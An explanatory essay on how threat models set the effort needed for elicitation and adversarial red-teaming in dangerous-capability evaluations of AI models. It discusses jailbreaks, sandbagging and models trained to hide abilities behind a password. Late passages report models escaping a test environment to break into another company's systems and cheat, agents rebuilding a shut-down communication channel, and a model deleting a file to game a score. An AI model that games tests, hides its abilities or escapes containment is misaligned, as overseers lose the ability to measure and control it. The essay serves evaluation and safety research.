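# Elicitation and red-teaming in dangerous-capability evaluations: how the threat model decides what is needed

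## What do elicitation and red-teaming each measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that cause harm on their own. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent laboratories run them too. There is little alternative to testing, because developers train a model instead of building each ability into it. As Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024), this means developers do not know what a model can do until they try it.

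Elicitation measures what a model can do on a task by using prompting, tools, extra computation or further training to bring out its full ability. Adversarial red-teaming measures how well a system's safeguards hold when people or programs play the attacker and try to get harmful results past them. These safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. How much of either an evaluator needs depends on the threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what access and resources.

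### From a threat to a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of planning a test. A decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. This worry is too broad to test, so the decision maker narrows it to a threat model of developers who already work at the infrastructure they might attack. These developers can program and know the site, so help with either would add little and the test can leave it out. They lack the skill to move from one machine to the rest of the network while running harmful code, so the test should measure that ability.

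The planners then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. In the example, they set it at code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the figure during test design, because agreeing on where danger begins is much harder once the score is known.

Instead of running the real attack, evaluators build a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the harmful one. Here it might use a simulated network. Barnett and Thiergart say that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the damage without the proxy skill, failure at the proxy doesn't show that the model is incapable of the damage. A proxy can also be harder than the real task. Gekker and colleagues cite an earlier set of tests that ran without internet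 access for safety reasons, although a real attacker would be online.

Elicitation starts once the task is built. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, give it a command line or a web browser, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also place the model inside an agent scaffold, a program that lets it work in repeated steps and revise its work. Some evaluators also train the model further on similar tasks.

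The evaluators then run the task and score it in a way that depends on the threat model. Only a finished task counts if the concern is a model acting alone, but credit for each completed part is more informative if the concern is a model helping a person, who may be able to do the rest.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how high a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The evaluator is therefore extrapolating from the proxy to what other people, or the model itself, could achieve later, whereas an exam mark only records what a student did on the day.

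Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, gives a recent example of comparing results with a threshold. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks for which Anthropic had marked 0.80 as a notable score. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did poorly on another automated test, though Anthropic doubts that this test measures much. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and released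 Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The judgement about the higher threshold relied heavily on expert opinion. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the checks for the higher thresholds have become "largely vibe checks" because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. This criticism has some merit, since two of the chemistry experts Anthropic consulted rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while another gave it zero.

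Crossing a threshold is supposed to change what the developer does. When OpenAI decided that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework, it tightened isolation, encrypted the model's stored checkpoints and increased monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What a low score can mean

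A high score on a sound test is strong evidence that a model has the capability being tested. Low scores are more problematic because the usual procedure, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, assumes that a model is probably safe to deploy if evaluators cannot get it to do the proxy task.

A model playing the video game Pokémon FireRed might never leave the first town for several reasons. It may be unable to read the screen well enough to find the way, or it may refuse to play, saying that language models cannot play games. The program that passes its button presses to the game may have a bug, or the evaluator may have stopped the run after an hour when a day would have been enough. The score is the same in each case, but only the failure to read the screen is evidence of inability. Inability does seem to have been the main obstacle for earlier Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude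 Fable 5 Mythos 5*, they struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 beat it with a minimal setup that gave it only vision. If the extra tools had let the older models beat the game, their failures without those tools would have been due to the setup.

The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out a procedure for dealing with this problem. Evaluators use one set of tasks for practice and another for the final measurement, and they read the failed runs to find out what went wrong. METR calls some failures "spurious", such as when the software cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. A small fix removes such a failure on nearly any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs"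 fall between the two, because a fix for one task may do harm on another, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

Evaluators fix spurious failures even during the final measurement, or count those runs as successes. They try in good faith to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but count any that remain as failures in the final score. They may handle tradeoffs either way.

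A developer who hopes for a low score has a reason to label a failure real rather than spurious, so METR suggests letting a third party read the transcripts and check the labels. As a rough test, it suggests that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour, and that the same failure should recur in the same direction. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

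Let *s* be the score that the evaluators measured, *s\** the best score that someone else could get from the same model, and *T* the threshold. The difference *s\** − *s* is the elicitation gap. Evaluators want to know whether *s\** is below *T*, but they have measured only *s*. Better elicitation narrows the gap but cannot prove that it is zero. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, can also cause a gap.

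Scores can also be too high. Gekker and colleagues mention an AI system that had to produce output identical to a file's contents. It deleted the file, submitted nothing, and earned a nearly perfect score. A model may also have seen the answers during training. Such errors lead to needless restrictions and can reduce trust in the tests, but they do not cause a dangerous model to pass.

Refusal is the only cause of low scores that developers know how to remove almost entirely. They do this by testing a helpful-only model, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in its expert exercises and in its automated tests for the lower weapons threshold, so it took several of those scores from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the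 biology tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Results for another model, Claude Opus 5, show why testing both versions is worthwhile. Anthropic reported that, in a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an operation by itself, while the fully trained version refused. An evaluator with access only to the trained version would have seen the refusals and learned nothing about the model's underlying ability.

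Outside testers do not always get that choice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists access options ranging from the ordinary interface with its filters on, through the same interface with the filters off, to a helpful-only or base model (one without the training that makes it refuse). A tester using the ordinary interface measures ability and protection together, and cannot easily separate them afterwards.

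### Three activities behind the word "red-teaming"

People use "red-teaming" loosely. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 United States executive order that used the term for organised testing to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, a description that fits nearly any careful test. The term covers at least three activities, which are used to answer different questions.

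Red-teaming can test the safeguards of a deployed system. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs, whose testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. They did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. The same model without the safeguards, called Mythos 5.1, produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test built around old flaws in the Firefox browser. The tasks differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the Trajectory Labs result measures Fable's safeguards, and it would badly understate the model's ability if used to measure that instead.

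In another activity, experts stand in for a malicious user to see how much help a model gives. Anthropic also calls this red-teaming in the same system card. Its biology and chemistry specialists generally worked with a helpful-only snapshot, which had no refusal training and so almost no refusals to overcome. They developed catastrophic scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, did something similar for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how its scientists asked a "railfree" variant of the model biological questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

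The remaining activity is to build a model that stands in for an uncooperative one. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew what each model could do, they could check whether an elicitation technique revealed the hidden ability. Redwood Research uses the term "bounding adversary" for any stand-in, whether a team of testers or a modified model, that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The term is useful, but it covers two very different substitutions. The team stands in for a hostile user, so how good it has to be depends on the attackers in the threat model, while the modified model stands in for a system that might itself be hiding something.

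OpenAI distinguishes elicitation from red-teaming in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Before launching ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios, from start to finish, on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves and how much it could help a novice. OpenAI calls this "subject-matter expert probing" and writes that it is "different from red teaming, which aims to stress test specific safeguards".

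OpenAI's usage is clearer, so from here on "adversarial red-teaming" means only attacks on a system's safeguards. Expert probing of a model without safeguards counts as elicitation, as does work with a stand-in for an uncooperative model.

Much of the disagreement over whether red-teaming is necessary comes from confusing these activities. Someone who calls it indispensable may be thinking of biologists who discover that a model is more useful than its test scores suggested, while someone who calls it pointless for a weak model may be thinking of weeks spent defeating filters on a model that has no dangerous capabilities, and both can be right. The version of the system that testers receive often determines which activity they carry out. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* allows for testers to work on several versions during one campaign.

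### Two arguments for safety

Developers use the results in two main arguments that a release is acceptably safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This could be wrong if stronger elicitation would have revealed the ability. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that its protections prevent misuse. An attack that nobody tried might still get past them.

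Ability is a property of the model, while protection depends on how a company offers it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to approved organisations in those fields. Because both are the same model, any inability argument for Fable in those fields must also cover Mythos, but a safeguards argument can cover Fable alone.

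*GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report on that model, gives a plain example of a safeguards argument. OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. It tested them for universal jailbreaks or other gaps using human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours. For OpenAI's later model Astra, *Path to Astra* lists the barriers as trained refusals, automatic classifiers that screen for abuse, and detection after the fact.

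A developer can also move to a safeguards argument without first establishing what the model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

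## How does the threat model set how hard evaluators must try?

The size of the elicitation gap depends on who else might use the model. The best score that someone else could get, *s\**, will be fairly low for an amateur with a weekend and much higher for an intelligence agency with a year. We therefore write *s\**(*A*) for the best score that adversary *A* could get. Evaluators have tried hard enough for a given threat model when their own score *s* is at least as high as *s\**(*A*) for every adversary in it.

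OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets roughly this standard for the company's own tests, which should approximate the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract. OpenAI therefore uses the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It also adjusts the effort to the adversary's access. If it planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it), it would also fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples.

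### The parts of an adversary

An attacker's skill at carrying out an attack matters separately from their skill at getting good work out of a language model. Evaluators are usually better than attackers at using models, but an attacker's subject knowledge is harder to match. That knowledge also changes what the test should measure.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this knowledge as part of a ladder to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as expertise, money or a laboratory, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. A novice lacks most of the rungs, so evaluators have to find out whether the model can supply a long series of them. For an expert, evaluators can concentrate on the few steps the expert finds difficult.

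A written test can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. CSIS describes two biology studies whose results differed by task. In one, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether novices completed a multi-stage task.

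An evaluator who wants to stand in for an expert team with a well-equipped laboratory would need tools similar to that team's. In August 2026, for example, researchers reported using AI models of genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs and got 16 working viruses. This took specially fine-tuned models, filtering software and a lot of laboratory screening.

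An adversary's access determines which techniques they can use. Someone using a chat product can only send prompts, and has to get them past the safeguards. If the developer sells a fine-tuning service, customers can also train the model on their own examples, so evaluators have to test fine-tuning too. An attacker with the weights can do all of this unmonitored and for as long as they like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, says red-teaming tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the company releases weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning, since fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove.

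Insiders may have little money, but they can often access internal versions of a model that have fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate large-scale research, developers should show that even malicious employees with the most access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says the controls should also restrain the company's chief executive.

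Money pays for computing, specialist staff and repeated attempts, while time lets people learn from their failures. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of attacker, which the research organisation RAND first drew up for the theft of model weights. The lowest level is one person with some professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is 1,000 leading experts with years of work and up to $1 billion. Insiders are in the middle level with criminal groups, which have far more resources, because a defender needs to invest about as much to stop either.

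Attackers also benefit from methods that others invent. When a researcher publishes a better scaffold, *s\**(*A*) can rise for every adversary able to run it, with almost no effort on their part. Public methods keep improving after the test, so evaluators have to consider what the public will know later as well as what it knows now.

The table below combines these parts. The people, time and budgets come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, except in the last row. Their levels describe attempts to break into AI companies, so the last two columns are inferences about what the same people could do with a model and what evaluators would need to stand in for them.

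| Adversary | People, time and budget | Likely access | Elicitation needed to stand in for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Chat product | Helpful-only model, clear prompts, public scaffolds |
| Lone professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Chat product, programming interface, any fine-tuning service | The above, plus expert prompting, custom tools, many attempts, and fine-tuning if customers can buy it |
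| Criminal or terrorist group | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | The above, and possibly stolen weights | A full-time specialist team and fine-tuning on the harmful task |
| Insider | Few resources, but significant access | Internal models and tools | Tests of internal versions, with the permissions that staff have |
| Leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Stolen weights are plausible | A large team with state expertise, which a company may be unable to assemble |
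| State's top-priority programme | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Assume the weights | No realistic private stand-in |
| Everyone, after public release | No limit | Weights, permanently | No fixed team is enough, so forecasts and a wide margin are necessary |

Evaluators can try too hard when the threat model concerns less capable adversaries. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. If a virologist gets a dangerous result from the model, much of it may be due to the virologist's own skill. Overestimating the model's help to a novice in this way is safe, but it could lead a developer to restrict a model that a novice could do little with.

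### Putting testers in the attacker's place

In the Redwood Research post on when elicitation bounds risk, Joshua Clymer uses "human-bounding elicitation" for the general method of setting an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. A team of testers acts as the adversary. If the team can't get the model to a dangerous level, a weaker attacker presumably can't either. Clymer uses "generalization-bounding elicitation" for limiting the risk that the model itself behaves worse in deployment than it did in the test.

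A team's best result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better team might get more out of it, but it can still be an upper bound on what one weaker attacker will get. That upper bound is compatible with OpenAI's view, repeated in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that any one-time elicitation is a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the same distinction in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they argue that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit, not the system's full potential.

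They doubt that evaluators meet even this lower standard in practice. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations were missing important routes to harm or eliciting too little of the models' capability. They also point out that evaluators' main advantages over attackers are access to models without safety training and the ability to fine-tune. An attacker who steals the weights can also fine-tune the model, and can use this to undo most of the effect of safety training. So an argument that evaluators are better at elicitation than attackers has to assume that nobody will steal the model.

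Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. He argues that the contractors outnumber the likely pool of such terrorists and that each is probably more skilled. Comparing working hours shows how far this argument extends. If the contractors have six weeks before launch and work 40 hours a week, they work 100 × 6 × 40 = 24,000 hours in total. The numbers of people in the table below come from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The six weeks, the working week and the exact durations are illustrative.

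| Adversary | Assumed effort | Hours | The contractors' hours in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional | 1 person for 6 weeks | 240 | 100 times as many |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 10 people for 26 weeks | 10,400 | 2.3 times as many |
| Leading state agency | 100 people for 52 weeks | 208,000 | About a ninth |
| State's top-priority programme | 1,000 people for 3 years | 6,240,000 | 1/260 |

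At an assumed $100 an hour, the contractors would cost $2.4 million, which is over twice the criminal group's whole budget and about a quarter of the state agency's. By either measure, the team is much stronger than a lone attacker, somewhat stronger than a criminal group, and much weaker than a state.

The example is convincing for any single terrorist, but two of its assumptions need checking. One is the size of the pool. If 50 people each had an independent 2% chance of getting dangerous help, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though a single tester of the same ability would fail 49 times out of 50. Clymer is therefore right to compare the team with the whole pool. But the contractors stop at launch, while the pool can keep trying for as long as the model is available. With the figures above, 100 lone professionals would spend 24,000 hours in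 total. They would duplicate much of each other's work, unlike a team that shares what it learns, so the contractors would still have the advantage if both groups spent the same number of hours.

The other assumption is that the contractors are more skilled than the attacker. It fails if the contractors are good programmers and the attacker is a disgruntled virologist. CSIS thinks AI is more likely to strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider than to let a malicious novice make a biological weapon. Some lone attackers could be insiders of this kind. The team therefore needs at least a few people who know as much about the subject as the most expert attacker in the threat model, because adding more people without that knowledge doesn't help much.

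When the threat model includes a state, evaluators can't show that they match the attacker's skill or its labour. Barnett and Thiergart note that the full extent of states' capabilities is classified, so evaluators can't be sure what they would have to match, even if they hired many more contractors.

It also fails against the research community as a whole. Clymer writes that a developer "probably cannot produce a bounding adversary" for all of machine learning research. He doesn't think this undermines the terrorist example, because terrorists benefit from the community's work only by reading its papers, which the testers can read too. This is a good reply while the testers are still working and the developer can still restrict the model. But once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, and an attacker can apply methods developed two years later.

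### How long a result lasts

Comparing labour and skill is easiest in what Clymer calls a stationary deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change as outsiders find better prompts and developers add new tools. Clymer suggests that developers either forecast these improvements or treat the deployment as a series of short stationary periods, repeating the evaluation for each one with the latest methods. Repeating the evaluation works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

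The time between tests then depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If better methods add *g* points a month to the score an attacker can get, a result *s* remains valid for *m* months as long as *s* + *gm* stays below the threshold *T*. Suppose a model scores 40 against a threshold of 60 and methods add 3 points a month. Attackers could reach 58 after six months and 61 after seven, so testing every six months would be just enough. But nobody knows *g* in advance, and a single new scaffold can raise the score as much as years of ordinary progress would.

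Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, turned these ideas into a written rule. Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information.

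For elicitation, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources for their findings to be extrapolated to realistic attackers. The researchers had to assume that attackers could jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they had to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to consider how much scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting would improve the model's performance. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused as rarely as possible. If Anthropic could not make its case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

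The word "extrapolate" meant that a small team could stand in for a larger adversary if someone estimated what the larger one would have added. Anthropic did not specify how to make this estimate. It left some headroom in case someone fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's own products or stole it in the months after testing, but admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate. The criterion therefore described the right adversary but did not establish how much work evaluators had to do.

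Anthropic required a full reassessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The other was six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic counted calendar months because it could not measure the improvement directly.

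Anthropic (2026) explains in the history of its policy that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were still refining their elicitation, and that it extended the interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers or having the model reason in steps. The longer interval gave evaluators time to do better work, but each result then had to cover twice as many months of other people's progress.

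Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety against particular adversaries. These are individuals and relatively small teams at the lower weapons threshold, and include well-resourced teams at the higher one, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For automated research, they include users backed by top-tier states. Version 3.4 describes the adversaries more fully than version 2.2 did, but leaves more to judgement about how to test for them.

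### Do skilled attackers need the model?

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models did not cover the strongest attackers, including states that target the company specifically. Anthropic's reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. If this is right, evaluators don't need to match what a state could do, which would be impossible.

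Barnett and Thiergart expand on this argument. Getting the most out of a model takes effort that a skilled attacker could instead spend on the attack itself. As long as AI systems don't greatly exceed human abilities, such an attacker may find it easier to work without the model. The model may be the better option if it offers new abilities or large savings. This can be true even of a system below human level, if it allows automation on a scale that no group of people could manage. The argument depends on the attacker's incentives, so it weakens as models improve.

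The condition no longer holds in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and OpenAI later decided that the model had reached that level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. A skilled team would have good reason to invest in such a model. CSIS reports that AI can now find and exploit flaws at a speed and scale beyond teams of human experts.

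The evidence on biology is more mixed. Models beat expert baselines on some laboratory troubleshooting tests in 2025, and the bacterial virus work shows that a capable team can gain from specialised models. But such a team still has to obtain materials and do the experiments. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below its higher weapons threshold. Barnett and Thiergart's condition therefore still partly holds in biology, but evaluators need to check it for each model.

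It is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a model cannot supply enriched uranium or a specialised facility. Even so, CSIS cites a 2025 paper in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. A model may be able to supply the knowledge these states lack.

A test strong enough for amateurs and criminals may therefore not cover everyone. If skilled attackers have a reason to use the model and the evaluators can't match their skill, a low score is little evidence of what those attackers could do. The developer can treat the model as dangerous anyway, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Safety then depends more on safeguards and the security of the weights.

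### Threats with no hostile user

Some threat models contain no attacker. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to CSIS, they exploited an unknown flaw, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the task, but nobody had asked for the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the incident as one of two developments that made stronger monitoring and containment during training more urgent.

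Ordinary users, including the developer's own staff, draw out the model's abilities here because they want it to be as useful as possible, even though there is no adversary. Evaluators should therefore get at least as much out of the model as its most capable legitimate users will, with the same tools, permissions and running time. They have little need to defeat refusals, because these users aren't asking for anything forbidden.

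Ordinary use can still be demanding, and it includes mistakes. CSIS describes a timeline in which, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents recreated their communication channel. A short test with well-designed tasks would probably have missed this. Evaluators looking for accidents need long runs, several agents working together, and some tasks with errors, because real staff will make such errors.

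Automated AI research is the clearest case for the ordinary-use standard. The concern is that a model could help develop more powerful models faster than people can manage the risks. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. One sign would be that the rate of progress doubles and automated research could plausibly explain the doubling. OpenAI sets its "Critical" level at a superhuman research agent, or at a pace, sustained for several months, where a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

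A company can observe the rates of progress that these definitions use in its own work. This gives evaluators an unusual advantage, because they work at the same company as the people whose use of the model they need to match. If a model fails a test of a research task that engineers already use it for, the test is wrong. But the acceleration has begun by the time anyone can measure it, so tests of shorter tasks remain useful as a warning. Anthropic's 2025 policy used software tasks of two to eight hours as an early checkpoint.

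Matching the best ordinary use is enough only if the model does no more on its own than it does for a capable user. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be false for a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, since it could be much better at using its abilities than evaluators are at eliciting them. Such a system could also sandbag during the test, and evaluators who tried only as hard as human users would not discover the abilities it was hiding.

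## How much more can a model do when someone tries harder?

Even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming, extra effort can improve its score a lot or hardly at all. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training a model to follow instructions improved it on one measure as much as using more than 3,900 times the original training computation would have, but made no difference on many others. Evaluators therefore can't assume a standard size for the elicitation gap, which depends on the task, the work the developer has already done, and how much computation the model gets during the test.

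### Early estimates

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. Points on different tests aren't comparable, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with computation *C* scores 50% on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 60%. If training a model to score 60% without the technique would have taken computation *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as using five times the training computation would have.

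Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than can afford to train one. The table gives some of the estimates.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
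| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

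For example, the estimate for picking the best answer comes from comparing two models. A model with 6 billion weights, helped by a second model that rated its answers, beat a model with 175 billion weights that had no such help. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique improved performance at least as much as that extra computation did.

The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which a new technique does best. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. One fitted estimate came to 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the estimates look implausibly high. The variation between tasks is more useful to an evaluator than any single figure, because it shows that the gain on one kind of task can be a poor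 guide to the gain on another.

In one case, outside researchers built an agent scaffold called LATS that let OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 outperform GPT-4 on a set of programming problems when GPT-4 had only a basic prompt with a few worked examples. The scaffold used about 80 times as much computation per problem. GPT-4 would presumably have improved with it too, and ordinary programming is not a dangerous capability. But anyone who judged GPT-3.5 by its score with a basic prompt would have underestimated it by more than a generation of models.

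METR (2024) tested agents on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing programs and answering difficult questions using a browser. In a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded 5% of the time. With OpenAI's later training and the same scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time. METR got about as large an improvement by moving its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

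METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by adjusting the prompts, adding tools, and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose only to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless setup can also lower a score.

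The first gap may be too large, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The second may be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and left several obvious techniques untried. METR also used mostly ordinary tasks, which OpenAI had probably already trained the model to do well, so dangerous tasks may leave more room for improvement.

These results are compatible with the much larger gains in the 2023 review. Many of those gains came from adding something basic that the model lacked, as OpenAI did when it turned the raw GPT-4 into an assistant. A second team that starts from a well-trained assistant has less left to add. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that returns diminish when several techniques serve the same task. In 2024, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that basic fine-tuning was essential and that further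 work would help only a little. More computation didn't seem to help either, since METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

### Larger computation budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of the study, models released after November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. Older models soon stopped improving as the budget grew, because they planned poorly and lost track of what they had done. Models solved about 8% of AISI's harder tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

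Larger token budgets also improve results outside cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that when AISI raised the budget from one million to ten million tokens, success rose by about 25% on software engineering tests and about 22% on mathematical and academic questions. On the cyber tasks, the newest models scored higher still with more than 100 million tokens.

A fixed token budget distorts results most on long tasks, where models are most likely to run out. AISI gives the example of The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack successfully. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, evaluators would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

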